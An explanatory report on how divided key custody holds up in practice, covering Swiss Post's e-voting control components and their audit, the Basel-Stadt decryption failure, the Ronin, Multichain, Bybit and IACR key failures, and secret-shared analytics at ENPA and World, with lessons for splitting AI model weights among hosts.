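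The canton finishes the decryption on a computer with no network connection. The last part of the key comes from the passwords of the members of an electoral board, and Swiss Post has no access to that part. Staatskanzlei des Kantons Basel-Stadt's *E-Voting Basel-Stadt* lists three such computers. One prepares the ballot and the codes for the polling cards, one mixes and decrypts the votes, and one checks the result.

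A small example shows how several parties can decrypt a vote without ever assembling the key. It uses two online components instead of four, and every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 23. The components' secret numbers are 2 and 3, and the canton's is 4. Each party publishes 2 raised to the power of its secret. Multiplying the three results gives 4 × 8 × 16 = 512, which leaves a remainder of 6, the public key.

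The arithmetic in this example is modulo 23. The voter's device picks a random number, say 5. It sends 2⁵, which is 9, along with the vote multiplied by 6⁵, which is 2. A vote coded as 3 is therefore sent as 6. To recover the factor of 2, each party raises 9 to the power of its own secret, which gives 12, 16 and 6. The product of these is 2, and dividing 6 by 2 gives the vote, 3. Without the canton's contribution, the product is 8, and dividing 6 by 8 gives 18 instead of 3. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone could find secrets this small by trial and error.

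Article 8 of the Federal Chancellery's Ordinance on Electronic Voting (2022) requires voting secrecy and the proofs of a correct count to hold even if only one control component in each group works correctly. Under the same article, trust in each group depends on its components being designed differently and operated and supervised independently.

*Auditing the Swiss Post E-voting System* (Ford, 2022) illustrates the benefit with an example in which each of the four components has a 1% chance of compromise in a year. If the components are independent, the chance that an attacker compromises all four is 1 in 100 million, while the infrastructure costs only about four times as much. Ford, a computer scientist at the university EPFL, adds that real components are never fully independent.

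The design makes the system less reliable because a count needs all four components. If each had an independent 1% chance of being unavailable on counting day, the chance that at least one was missing would be 3.9%. A 3-of-4 key would cut the chance of a failed count to about 0.06%, but an attacker would then need only three components. If each component also had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of an attacker getting enough of them would rise from 1 in 100 million to about 4 in a million. Ford thought the Swiss choice could be justified because a design that needs every component is much simpler to build.

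### The ban on reaching two components

The annex to the ordinance contains the two rules on staff. Under number 3.14, nobody may gain logical access (logging in) or physical access (getting at the machine itself) to a trustworthy component without another person becoming aware of it. This is close to the military two-person rule.

Under number 3.15, a person with either kind of access to one control component "may not have access to any other control component". Two colleagues who always visited all four servers together would comply with number 3.14 but break number 3.15.

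Number 3.15 also requires the components' hardware, operating systems and monitoring to be "as distinct as possible". That wording leaves room to weigh diversity against cost, but the sentence about people has no such qualification.

The ban covers only a person's current access, so an engineer who gives up access to component 1 before starting work on component 3 complies. The payment card rules also count what a custodian knew before. Swiss Post limits the damage by erasing the components' data after each ballot, once the canton requests it and any appeals are over. A secret copied during one ballot is therefore probably useless in the next, but someone who collected all the secrets from one ballot, including the canton's, could still read its votes years later.

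Number 3.15 does not address shared managers either, so the teams for all four components can report to the same person. The payment card rules try to prevent this.

### How Swiss Post controls logins and visits

Swiss Post has four teams, CC1 to CC4, each responsible for one component. An administrator who wants to log in has to ask the Operations Control Center, which checks their identity and looks for a service ticket or change request that explains the login. The center then issues a one-time token for the three Linux components, while for the Windows component it temporarily adds the administrator to a group with access.

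The center's staff grant access to the networks where the components are but cannot reach those networks themselves. Two people from different teams must take part in each session, and those involved sign a report.

The administrator connects through a jumphost, a gateway server that leads to only one component and records the session. Swiss Post added these dedicated gateways shortly before a 2024 audit, the Federal Chancellery's *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system*. The recordings go to a central log system, and the administrators of the control components cannot alter them. After each ballot, Swiss Post compares the components' own access logs with the center's list of approvals, which should reveal any unapproved login.

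Only the Datacenter & Connectivity team has physical access to the machines, and its members may not log in to the components.

Most of this work takes place between ballots. Staff reinstall a control component from scratch, offline, instead of updating it. Swiss Post makes no changes on the weekend of the count, and in an emergency its staff may enter the system only in a monitored session with representatives of the affected cantons, so people outside the company can observe the riskiest interventions. These limits are practical because ballots take place only a few times a year and most maintenance can wait.

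The arrangements for logins are thorough. Adamiste reports that Swiss Post has a dedicated team for each component, but also mentions an operating-system team that installs and manages the systems underneath. The audit does not explain whether each member of that team works on only one component.

### One name in the log and six people with access to everything

Until 2022, the cantons or the system's operator commissioned the security certifications. In 2019 Swiss Post's source code became public, and independent experts found serious flaws that the certifiers had missed. The Federal Chancellery therefore took over most of the examinations (Federal Chancellery, *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights*, 2022).

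It hired the security company SCRT, now part of Orange Cyberdefense. In its third round, in spring 2023, SCRT found that Swiss Post still failed one of five requirements left over from the previous round, and attributed the failure to the requirement's imprecise wording. SCRT's fifth audit, in September and October 2025, was a complete reassessment with 124 criteria.

The auditors judged that Swiss Post complied with the ordinance to a high degree. But on 17 September they visited one of the data centres and found two breaches of the rules on physical access. The log for the last physical interventions on the control components contained only one name, so nobody had applied the two-person principle. All six members of the Datacenter & Connectivity team also had access to all four components.

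The physical access described in the second finding undid much of the separation described above. Using four teams, four gateways and four operating systems makes it harder to attack several components over the network, but does not stop a technician with physical access to every machine. Suppose, for illustration, that one technician in 1,000 would abuse such access in a given year. The chance that at least one of six technicians would do so is then about 0.6%, roughly 600,000 times the 1 in 100 million that Ford calculated for independent components.

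A technician at the rack would still have had to extract the secrets from the machines, and the ordinance requires critical data to be encrypted in storage. Reading the votes would also have required the canton's part of the key. The return codes were more exposed, because the proof that return codes reveal a changed vote assumes that at least one of the four components is honest. Adamiste's summary mentions no sign that anyone misused the access.

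### New locks, the same six people

Swiss Post responded quickly with a new procedure, in force since 7 October 2025. The keys to the equipment racks are kept in safes, and the people who work on the machines don't know the codes, so somebody else has to open the safe and supervise the visit. Each component also has its own rack with a unique lock, and each rack key has its own safe. The detailed entry on number 3.15 still lists the separate racks as planned for December, but the audit's summary cites a report of 2 December confirming that the work was done.

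These measures prevent unaccompanied visits. They are a less convincing answer to the ban on reaching two components, because they change the locks but not who is allowed in. Adamiste does not describe the six technicians as being divided among the four components. On that description, a technician could work at the first rack on Monday and the third on Thursday, with a supervisor each time.

Whether this is legal depends on what "access" means. If it means being able to reach a machine alone, none of the technicians has access to any component and Swiss Post complies. If it includes supervised visits, all six technicians may still have access to all four components. The broader meaning seems more natural, since number 3.14 already deals with unaccompanied visits and the ban in number 3.15 would otherwise add little for technicians.

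The auditors accepted the new arrangement and marked both rules as passed. They were stricter about some less important rules. For example, they recorded that Swiss Post broke the literal requirement to process all data in Switzerland, because it keeps its source code and documentation on a server in the United States. They then explained why this was harmless. They could have treated the six technicians the same way, by recording the overlap and arguing that supervision makes it tolerable.

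A strict reading would require more staff. If four of the six technicians each took one component, the other two could each act as deputy for one component only, leaving two components without a deputy. If the supervisor also counts as having access, four components need eight people, or twelve with one deputy for each pair.

Access could also overlap through the safe codes, since Adamiste does not identify who knows them. Someone who knew the codes to all four safes could get all four rack keys, but would presumably also need permission to enter the room to reach the racks.

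### What the auditors took on trust

The audit relied mostly on interviews and documents. The auditors assumed that Swiss Post's staff answered honestly and that the measures described in the documents were in place and worked. They directly observed only one part of the system, a data-centre room with control components, and found both breaches there.

The company had written concepts for access to the components and for physical access to the data centre, but neither prevented what the auditors saw. More visits would probably have turned up more problems, though one room is too small a sample to estimate how many. Swiss Post says it runs the systems in two data centres at different locations, and in two rooms at one of them.

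The auditors appear to have checked the repair only from documents. They based their conclusion on the report of 2 December, and Adamiste mentions no second visit. An unannounced site inspection a few months later would be better evidence, because a new procedure is usually most reliable just after an audit.

The audit's detailed tables mark numbers 3.14 and 3.15 as "Pass" and list no finding, because Swiss Post had corrected the problems by the time the auditors finished. The breaches appear in the summary and in the text of the entries, so a regulator that collected only the final marks would not learn that six people had been able to reach every component.

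### What the four components still share

| Element | Separate for each component | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Teams CC1 to CC4 | Swiss Post employs them all |
| Operating system | Red Hat, Debian, Ubuntu, Windows | – |
| Hardware | Its own physical server | Three servers are the same model |
| Network | Its own network and gateway | One center approves all logins |
| Monitoring | Logs kept logically apart | One central system |
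| Premises | Its own rack and lock | One data-centre provider and one team of technicians |
| Voting software | – | Swiss Post develops it for the whole system |

Swiss Post says it uses shared equipment because standard servers are more efficient to run and easier to maintain, and because four separate monitoring systems would add a great deal of complexity and conflict with the principle of managing logs centrally. The argument about monitoring is reasonable, because a central team can notice the same suspicious login on two components, which four separate teams might miss. But an administrator of the central system might be able to hide activity on all four components.

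The three identical servers are probably a smaller risk than the shared staff, though not a negligible one. Such servers have a built-in management tool that lets an administrator control the machine remotely, even when the operating system is not running. A flaw in that tool could affect three components at once, whatever operating system they use. Swiss Post requires the same approval for these tools as for ordinary logins, which helps against misuse by staff but not against an outsider who exploits such a flaw.

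Using four operating systems also does not protect against errors in the voting software. Swiss Post's main defence against these is openness. It publishes the source code, independent experts check that the finished programs match it, and staff compare digital fingerprints before installing anything.

PostFinance, Swiss Post's banking subsidiary, provides the data centre. Different teams run the components, but they all work under the same parent company, so a senior manager or a court could order access to all of them. Background checks do not remove that risk. Swiss Post asks for a criminal record extract when people join or change jobs, and team leaders may also ask for a certificate from the debt enforcement office.

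### The case for separate operators

Ford's calculation supports using separate operators, because it holds only to the extent that the components are independent, and a shared employer is an obvious source of dependence between them. In the 2021 design that Ford examined, Swiss Post ran three of the four mixing components and the canton ran the last one. Ford found that Swiss Post had taken many important steps to keep the components independent but lacked other desirable measures. The audit also called for Swiss Post to document which roles and devices need independent management and how it would ensure this in practice.

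Ford did not think this was a reason to stop the trials. The audit found no critical vulnerability and supported cautious use by a limited group of voters. Ford thought some improvements might have to wait for a redesign of the whole system, perhaps after another five to ten years of investment.

The law already allows separate operators. A canton may run its own system, use another canton's or hire a private company, and it may delegate the control components to private providers. Number 3.15 does not require those providers to be different companies, so four teams at one company can satisfy it.

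In the 2021 consultation on the new rules, respondents raised fundamental questions about the responsibilities of the federal government, the cantons and the suppliers. According to the Federal Chancellery's explanation of the reform, the government would address such reservations in the medium to longer term, through measures it had agreed with the cantons in 2020.

Cost and the lack of suppliers make it difficult to have separate operators. Switzerland had two systems until 2019, but the canton of Geneva gave up its own and only Swiss Post returned to the market. The cantons estimated that the first stage of the reform would cost them 1.2 to 1.5 million francs, and that later measures would cost another 3.4 to 4.1 million plus about 1 million a year. These amounts cover the whole reform, and the Federal Chancellery expected a few cantons to bear them for a long time. Paying several operators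 to keep staff on call for a few ballots a year would add to these costs.

In November 2026, Swiss Post confirmed to Fichter that a second company, the telecoms operator Swisscom, would run part of the infrastructure from the start of 2028. Inside IT's *E-Voting* (2026) reports that Swisscom will process public data such as the date of a ballot, the questions and the candidates' names, while the components that protect secrecy and verifiability stay with Swiss Post. The arrangement does not separate the control components. Some people involved told Fichter that the outsourcing goes further, which Swiss Post firmly denied.

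The plan avoids giving an outside supplier access to all four components, which would have created another overlap. But it does not have Swisscom run one or two of them, which would have prevented any single company's staff from reaching all four, although the federal government is the main owner of both companies.

### Basel-Stadt's unreadable votes

The canton's part of the key caused the most serious failure so far. In the national vote of 8 March 2026, Basel-Stadt could not decrypt any of the 2,048 votes it had received electronically. Kanton Basel-Stadt's official result, *Eidgenössische Abstimmung vom 8. März 2026* (2026), lists them as unreadable and not counted. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) reports that all the keys to the electronic ballot box failed, and that about 10,300 citizens living abroad had been entitled to vote electronically.

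Swissinfo later traced the problem to a USB stick and reported that the public prosecutor had opened an investigation into possible electoral fraud. The explanation may still change, because the cantons' joint review, Canton of Neuchâtel's *Incident de Bâle-Ville* (2026), allows for further conclusions from an outside analysis that Basel-Stadt commissioned.

Basel-Stadt suspended its trials and had not resumed them by the end of November. After a voter in Alsace complained, its government accepted that it had violated her political rights. She also wanted a finding that the canton's chancellery had breached its duty of care, but the Federal Supreme Court declared her appeal inadmissible because the government had already granted her original request.

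There is no sign that anyone stole a key or had too much access. The incident shows that when decryption requires every part of a key, losing one part can make the votes impossible to decrypt. Swiss Post could not decrypt them for the canton because the system denies it the last part. Giving the electoral board spare keys protects against such a loss only if the spares don't depend on the same device or procedure, and in Basel-Stadt all the keys failed together.

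## Four failures of supposedly independent key holders

Between 2022 and 2025, four organisations that had divided control of a key among several holders lost money or data anyway. Three handled cryptocurrency, and the fourth was an association of cryptologists. The cryptocurrency failures are unusually easy to study because anyone can follow the stolen money on a public ledger and the victims often publish explanations within days.

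The four used different cryptography. Ronin and Bybit gave each holder a complete key and released money once enough keys had signed. Multichain had several machines jointly compute a signature from shares of one key. The cryptologists' trustees each contributed a partial decryption, as the Swiss voting components do. In every case, though, the smallest coalition is the fewest people who together can reach enough keys or shares.

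| Case | Rule | Supposed holders | Real smallest coalition | Weak point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 keys | Validators with several operators | Staff of one company | Leftover access | About $625 million |
| Multichain, 2023 | More than one node | Separate node operators | The chief executive | Hidden ownership | More than $127 million |
| Bybit, 2025 | 3 of 6 signatures | Six signers | No signers, and one developer's access at a supplier | Common tool | About $1.46 billion |
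| IACR, 2025 | 3 of 3 keys | Three trustees | Three trustees, as intended | No overlap, but no spare | An election result |

### Ronin: a permission that outlived its purpose

Sky Mavis created the Ronin blockchain for its online game *Axie Infinity*. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, a service that locks coins on one blockchain and issues equivalent coins on another. The bridge released money only if five of nine computers, called validators, signed. Sky Mavis ran four of them, so its staff needed only one more signature to release money.

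Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains where the fifth came from. In November 2021 the game had so many users that Sky Mavis asked for help from the Axie DAO, which Fortune (2022) describes as a decentralised organisation associated with the game. The DAO ran a validator and gave Sky Mavis permission to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

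On 23 March 2022, attackers who had broken into Sky Mavis's systems used its four keys and the DAO's signature to steal 173,600 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and 25.5 million USDC, a token tied to the dollar. The total was worth $625 million, according to Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*. The FBI later attributed the theft to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group.

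Sky Mavis could use the DAO's key without having a copy of it. A register of key holders would have correctly listed the DAO as the holder but missed Sky Mavis's ability to use the key. A register for split secrets should therefore list everyone who can cause a share to be used, including people who don't hold one.

If each of the other five validators had its own operator, an attacker without the old permission would have needed to break into two organisations, Sky Mavis and any one of the others. With the permission, breaking into Sky Mavis was enough. According to Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, the attackers started by deceiving a single employee. The post-mortem does not establish that this employee could have reached all five signatures alone, so the smallest coalition was between one person and a few colleagues.

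Ronin raised the threshold from five to eight and replaced all of Sky Mavis's validators. It had originally chosen five because some validators kept falling behind the others, and a higher threshold makes that problem worse. Suppose, for illustration, that each validator is independently out of action 5% of the time. The bridge would then stop about 0.003% of the time with a threshold of five, and about 7% of the time with a threshold of eight.

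The company also blamed the small number of validators. It soon increased the number from nine to 11, aimed for 21 within three months and eventually wanted more than 100. This explanation is less convincing than the company's account of events. The attackers would have had to break in five times if the nine validators had been independent. Increasing the number to a hundred would help little if one company could still use most of them.

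Sky Mavis also made changes unrelated to the number of keys. Nobody at the company had noticed the theft for six days, until a user complained that a withdrawal of 5,000 ether had failed. The company had no proper system for tracking large outflows, so it decided to require human approval for them. It also commissioned outside audits and planned to reopen the bridge on 28 June, three months after the theft. It promised to repay its users, partly from a $150 million funding round.

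### Multichain: many nodes, one account

Multichain also ran a bridge and apparently promised users more independence than Ronin had. The Fantom Foundation, a customer that later sued, said the user agreement described a network of nodes "incapable of one-person control", which implies a threshold of at least two.

On 21 May 2023, Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive, Zhaojun, from his home. In a statement reposted by the exchange Binance, the company said its staff then contacted the node operators and learned that their access keys no longer worked. It also said that all the servers were running under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could log in to. The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the police had also taken his computers, phones and hardware wallets.

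On 7 July, someone moved more than $127 million out of the bridge. Fantom claimed that this was possible because the chief executive had ultimate control over the assets. Multichain did not take part in *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), so the High Court of Singapore judge set out the facts mainly as Fantom asserted them and made no finding on their merits. Multichain's own statement is better evidence about the servers because the admission was embarrassing, although it also blamed a man who could not reply. Neither document establishes who took the money.

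Multichain was badly protected against both theft and loss. One person controlled all the nodes through a single account, and when that person disappeared, the operators couldn't access the nodes to repair or defend the bridge.

The node operators may well have been separate, conscientious people. They could do their work without knowing who rented the machines, and comparing their names would have shown no overlap. An auditor who asked for the cloud contracts and invoices would probably have found the problem quickly. For weight shares, this means checking who can suspend, copy or reassign each server as well as who works on it.

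Multichain shut down, so it made no reforms. The High Court of Singapore awarded Fantom $58,620.55 for one set of deposits and about $2.13 million for another. Fantom Foundation (2024) said its real aim was to have a court appoint a liquidator who could recover assets for everyone affected. In October 2025, liquidators were still trying to recover $63 million in stolen USDC, according to The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025).

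### Bybit: honest signers, one false screen

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, kept a large reserve of ether in a wallet that required signatures from three of six key holders. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) presumes that all the signers were Bybit staff. On 21 February 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to a wallet for everyday business. They had actually signed a change that gave attackers control of the reserve, and the attackers emptied it within minutes. The FBI blamed a group linked to North Korea, as it had after Ronin.

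The signers all used a web interface supplied by Safe. According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), the security firm Sygnia found that someone had altered the interface two days before the transfer, and that every machine used for the transfer had loaded the altered version. The attackers had got in through a Safe developer's computer. Sygnia found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems.

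CertiK, another security firm, reported that the last person to sign was Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who said that the interface had disguised the transaction for all the signers. A second, less important weakness was that he signed alongside his own staff, which the payment card rules on reporting lines try to prevent. This made no difference here, because the attackers did not need anyone to pressure anyone else.

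Bybit had six authorised people but hardly any dual authorization in NIST's sense, because the signers could not tell that something was wrong. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) explains that the signers saw a false interface and also relied on blind signing, which means approving data without being able to read what it will do. Three signatures therefore gave almost no more protection than one, even though the signers were not necessarily careless.

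Bybit reported moving most of its remaining funds out of Safe wallets the same day (Bybit, 2025). Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) lists nine security audits within a month and more than 50 new measures. Security experts now supervise each authorisation from start to finish. The exchange also adopted multi-party computation and expanded its use of hardware security modules (HSMs).

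Supervision would help only if the experts examine the transaction with something other than the signers' interface, because otherwise they would see the same false information. The new hardware makes keys harder to steal, but nobody stole a key from Bybit. An HSM will sign a fraudulent request unless it can show or check what the request does.

After the theft, Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced its credentials. It already had sensible safeguards. CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack* reports that only a few developers had privileged access, that Safe kept source code separate from the management of its infrastructure, and that changes needed several reviews. Reviewing changes does little to stop an attacker who can replace the finished software.

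### Overlap of people and overlap of tools

At Multichain, one person could exercise control that was supposed to be split among several people. Ronin had a similar overlap, but through a company and a forgotten permission. The fix in both cases is to remove someone's access. If the remaining holders are really separate, raising the threshold then forces an attacker to corrupt more people.

Neither step would have prevented the Bybit theft, even if all six signers had passed background checks and worked for different employers in different countries. Requiring all six signatures would probably have failed too, as long as the signers all relied on the same signing interface. An attacker who controls a tool all the custodians use does not need to find a dishonest one, and honest custodians have nothing to report.

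An organisation can limit this risk by spreading its custodians across several interfaces, on the model of the payment card rule for managers. If no more than two of the six signers use any one interface, an attacker who controls one interface still cannot get three signatures. Six signers need at least three interfaces for this. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance of taking over any given interface in a year. With one interface, the yearly risk is 1% whatever the threshold. With three independent interfaces, attackers must take over at least two, and the risk falls to about 0.03%.

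Real tools are rarely that independent, since two products may rely on the same software library. Using more tools also requires more training and maintenance. The alternative is to keep one tool and let people check it by other means. For example, PTI publishes the operating system of the computer that signs with the DNSSEC root key. A signer could also work out on a separate device what a transaction will do. If even one of Bybit's three signers had done this and stopped the transfer, the theft would probably have failed, or at least required another attempt.

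Each software update could expose all the hosts that hold weight shares to the same compromise. The hosts have to run compatible programs to compute together, so they may well get them from one developer. If that developer's update secretly sent each share to an outsider, separate teams of administrators would install it in good faith, and the outsider would soon have enough shares to reconstruct the weights.

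Updating one host first and watching it for a week would catch some faulty or malicious updates, but it would have missed the code at Safe, which activated only for transactions from Bybit's wallet and one other address. Somebody therefore has to inspect the program itself and confirm that the installed version matches the inspected one. Inspectors at different hosts should not all rely on the developer's word.

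### The IACR election: no overlap and no spare

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) elects its leaders with Helios, an online voting system. In 2025 the three members of its election committee served as trustees, and each held a private key. The association required all three keys to decrypt the result so that no two trustees could learn the outcome or read individual votes on their own.

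After the vote, two trustees supplied their parts of the decryption. The third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his key. IACR (2025) called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". It could not recover the result, so it declared the election void and scheduled a new one for 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates.

The custodians did not overlap, and the cryptography worked as the association intended. The loss resulted from setting the threshold equal to the number of keys, as happened in Basel-Stadt a few months later. Newser's *Cryptographers' Secret Vote Has One Bizarre Problem* quotes Ben Adida, who created Helios, as saying that managing secret keys is the hardest part, even for the world's best cryptographers.

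Such a rule also gives every custodian a veto. A custodian who dislikes a result can refuse to help decrypt it and claim to have lost the key, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether that is true. Nothing suggests that this happened at IACR. But a commercial host that could stop a model by withholding its share would have considerable bargaining power over the owner.

For the new election, the association lowered the threshold to two of three and gave the trustees a written procedure. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him. The new rule tolerates one lost key, but any two trustees can now decrypt without the third, which the old rule was meant to prevent. One commenter on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) made this point, and another suggested five trustees with a threshold of three.

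A small calculation shows the risks of each choice, assuming each trustee has a 1% chance of losing the key and a 1% chance of being willing to collude, independently of the others.

| Rule | Results lost, per million elections | Elections with enough colluders, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29,700 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 298 | 298 |
| 3 of 5 | 10 | 10 |

heise's *WTF* describes the change to two of three as a slight weakening of security. In this example the chance of collusion rises about 300-fold, but it starts from almost nothing, and the chance of losing the result falls by a factor of 100. That seems a reasonable trade for a scholarly society. The suggestion of three of five is better than two of three in both respects. It would need two more reliable trustees, though, and perhaps a change to the bylaws, under which the committee's three members serve as trustees.

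IACR could repair its mistake by asking members to vote again. A model's owner would be worse off if every weight share were needed and one were permanently lost, because without a backup they would have to train the model again. The owner therefore needs either a backup, which must also be split, or a threshold that allows for a lost share. A formal access policy can also require that enough people remain available, which a list of forbidden overlaps does not do.

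### Which lessons apply to audited operators

Cryptocurrency firms work under lighter supervision than banks or the operators of the DNSSEC root. NUS FinTech Lab describes guidelines that call for secure technology, recovery plans and regular vulnerability assessments, which are much less specific than the payment card rules on who may hold which component. Customers also have less protection. US deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 in a bank account, but cryptocurrency has nothing similar, according to Communications of the ACM.

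Multichain's failure is therefore the least likely to recur at an audited operator. An assessor who has to establish who controls each machine would very likely notice that one man rented all of them. Less obvious versions are still possible, such as two hosts with separate accounts whose parent companies have the same owner.

Audits of the NSA and Swiss Post found excessive access like Sky Mavis's even under strict supervision. But an audit may find such access only a year or two after someone should have removed it. The attackers at Ronin used a permission that was about three months out of date, so an assessment every two years could easily have come too late.

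The IACR failure has nothing to do with weak regulation, since Basel-Stadt had the same problem despite detailed federal rules and outside audits.

Bybit's failure probably applies most directly. The exchange said it had followed industry best practice, and its supplier already had restricted access, peer review and independent audits. Supervised organisations, including Swiss Post and PTI, also routinely share tools. Those two publish their software, which gives them an advantage over Bybit's signers, but only if outsiders examine it and compare it with what the machines run.

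These four failures cannot show how often divided control fails, because organisations whose key holders remained independent had no reason to publish a post-mortem. They do show that a determined attacker looks for one person through whom to reach the other custodians. At both Ronin and Bybit, the attackers deceived one such employee instead of corrupting several custodians separately. The weights of a frontier model would attract attackers with similar resources, and repaying the victims, as Sky Mavis promised to do, would not undo a theft of weights.

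## Independent operators computing on secret shares: exposure notifications and iris codes

The custodians of the DNSSEC root key meet for one afternoon a quarter, and the Swiss voting components run only around ballots. Two large systems have come closer to the constant computing that serving an AI model requires. During the pandemic, a US nonprofit and a federal health agency processed secret-shared statistics from millions of phones. World, the identity project formerly called Worldcoin, compares secret-shared iris scans to check that nobody registers twice. Both projects named the organisations holding the shares, but neither published a rule about which individuals could access the shares.

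### Two shares from every phone

Apple and Google's exposure notifications warned people whose phones had been near the phone of someone who later tested positive for COVID-19. Health authorities wanted to count these warnings without learning who received them. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes a system that does this using Prio, a method invented at Stanford in 2017.

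Each phone records its answers as a list of zeros and ones and splits every entry into two shares. One share is a random number, and the other is the entry minus that number. Here are three phones with one entry each, on the same eleven-hour clock as the earlier example of secret sharing:

| Phone | Entry | Share for server 1 (random) | Share for server 2 (entry minus random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 8 |
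| B | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 2 | 7 | 6 |

Each server adds up its own column and passes on only the total. The totals, 7 and 6, add up to 13. On this clock that is 2, which is the correct number of ones. Neither server learns any phone's entry.

A tampered phone could report 1,000 instead of 1. Each phone therefore attaches a proof that every entry z satisfies z × (z − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do. The servers check the proof by exchanging a few numbers, without seeing the entries.

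The phone also flips about one entry in 3,000 at random. This noise helps to hide individuals in the published totals, but the secrecy of a single report depends on the two servers keeping their shares separate. If they pooled them, the noise would give almost no protection, because they could read each entry with 99.97% certainty.

### Who ran the servers

| Organisation | Job | What it received |
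|---|---|---|
| Apple and Google | Collected reports from their own users' phones, checked that the phones were genuine and removed network addresses | Both shares, encrypted |
| Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind the web certificate service Let's Encrypt | Ran server 1 | One share of each report |
| National Cancer Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health | Ran server 2 | The other share |
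| MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government | Combined the totals for the health authorities | Totals only |

Hankus (2023) adds in *Supporting Pandemic Response using GAEN and ENPA* that the Linux Foundation for Public Health funded ISRG's server. The listed funder of ISRG's server was therefore not the government agency that ran the other server.

Reading a report required access at both ISRG and the National Cancer Institute. Finding out whose phone had sent it would also have required someone at Apple or Google, because the reports reached the two servers without network addresses.

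Apple had more power than the table suggests. Phones encrypted each share with the intended server's key, and an Apple-controlled authority certified those keys. Apple could in principle have certified two keys of its own and decrypted both shares as they passed through its collection server. It also writes the iPhone's operating system, so it could have read the answers before the phone split them. Nothing suggests that Apple did either, but the split protected users much better from the servers than from Apple.

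The published promises of independence concern organisations. *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022), an account by an ISRG engineer, defines non-collusion as no single organisation controlling both servers. Apple and Google require independent parties and assume they will not collude. Hankus lists a data-use agreement between each health authority and MITRE, but the agreement covers the results, not the shares. None of these documents has a rule for individual staff like the Swiss ban on access to two components. An engineer who left ISRG for the National Cancer Institute, or a contractor who worked for both, would not have broken any published rule.

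### Two clouds and their cost

The designers ran one server on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the other on Google Cloud, so that no cloud company hosted both shares. Google collected reports from Android phones and also hosted one of the servers, but it would still have needed the shares on AWS to reconstruct them.

This took considerable work. The software had to run on both clouds, which limited the use of features that only one of them offered. According to Geoghegan, a program on Amazon's cloud had to exchange credentials four times before it could fetch a file from Google's. The exchanges caused little delay, but they involved accounts and permissions at several organisations, and a mistake in any of them could have opened a security hole. A full test needed at least three organisations, which did not share a release process or even a calendar.

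Those difficulties make it tempting to let one team manage everything. The two servers also probably both ran ISRG's code, since ISRG developed the open-source aggregation software and Geoghegan refers to a single aggregator program that had to work on both clouds. Sharing that code would have exposed them to the same kind of risk as Bybit's signers.

By June 2021, ISRG had processed more than two billion device metrics from eleven states and Washington, D.C. Hankus later put the system's total at 61.9 billion data points, 3.7 billion of them from outside the United States. ISRG announced the system's shutdown on its *prio-server* page after the US public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023. Apple and Google switched off exposure notifications that September, according to Wehealth's *Exposure Notifications*.

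### Divvi Up and Firefox

ISRG turned what it had learned into Divvi Up, a general service for collecting statistics. An app sends one share to ISRG's server and the other to a third party's server. The service's first production user, in October 2023, was Horizontal, a nonprofit that supports human rights defenders. A week later Divvi Up announced that it would also collect usage statistics for Mozilla's Firefox browser.

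ISRG (2025) stated in its annual report that Divvi Up was in production and accounted for 19.2% of the organisation's spending from January to October. The technical standards behind the service were in the final stages of approval. The evidence for 2026 is thinner, but Civic Tech Field Guide's *Divvi Up* entry, modified in March 2026, lists the service as active, so it is probably still running.

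The annual report does not name the operator of the second server for Firefox, but it lists a Mozilla employee on ISRG's board. If Mozilla ran that server itself, an employee of the organization holding one secret share would sit on the board of the organization holding the other. This is a much weaker overlap than a shared administrator, because a board member normally has no login to the servers. An owner of model weights would still want a host to disclose such a connection.

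### World's iris codes

World photographs a person's eyes with a device called the Orb and converts the image of each iris into a string of bits, the iris code. Two scans of the same eye are never identical, so the system counts the bits that differ and treats a small enough number as a match. To enrol somebody, it has to compare the new code with every stored one.

World split the stored codes in 2024 and deleted the originals. It has since changed the cryptography, the hardware and the organisations that hold the shares.

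| | First version, 2024 | Three-party version, as audited in November 2024 | System launched in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Two | Worldcoin, Tools for Humanity and a third not yet chosen | Nethermind, University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, KAIST and a UC Berkeley centre |
| Hardware | 1,152 processor cores and 3.6 TB of memory in total | Clusters of graphics processors | Eight NVIDIA H100 processors per party |
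| Network | 5 gigabits per second across all parties | Direct links between graphics processors | Up to 3,200 gigabits per second per machine |
| Cloud | Not stated | AWS | AWS |

The figures for the first version come from the news site CryptoRank. The middle column comes from Least Authority's *SMPC Protocol (Second Review) Security Audit Report* (2024), commissioned by Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World's technology. The auditors found the code well organised and correctly implemented, but they objected to the choice of parties. Any two of the three shares were enough to rebuild an iris code, and two closely connected organisations would have held two of them.

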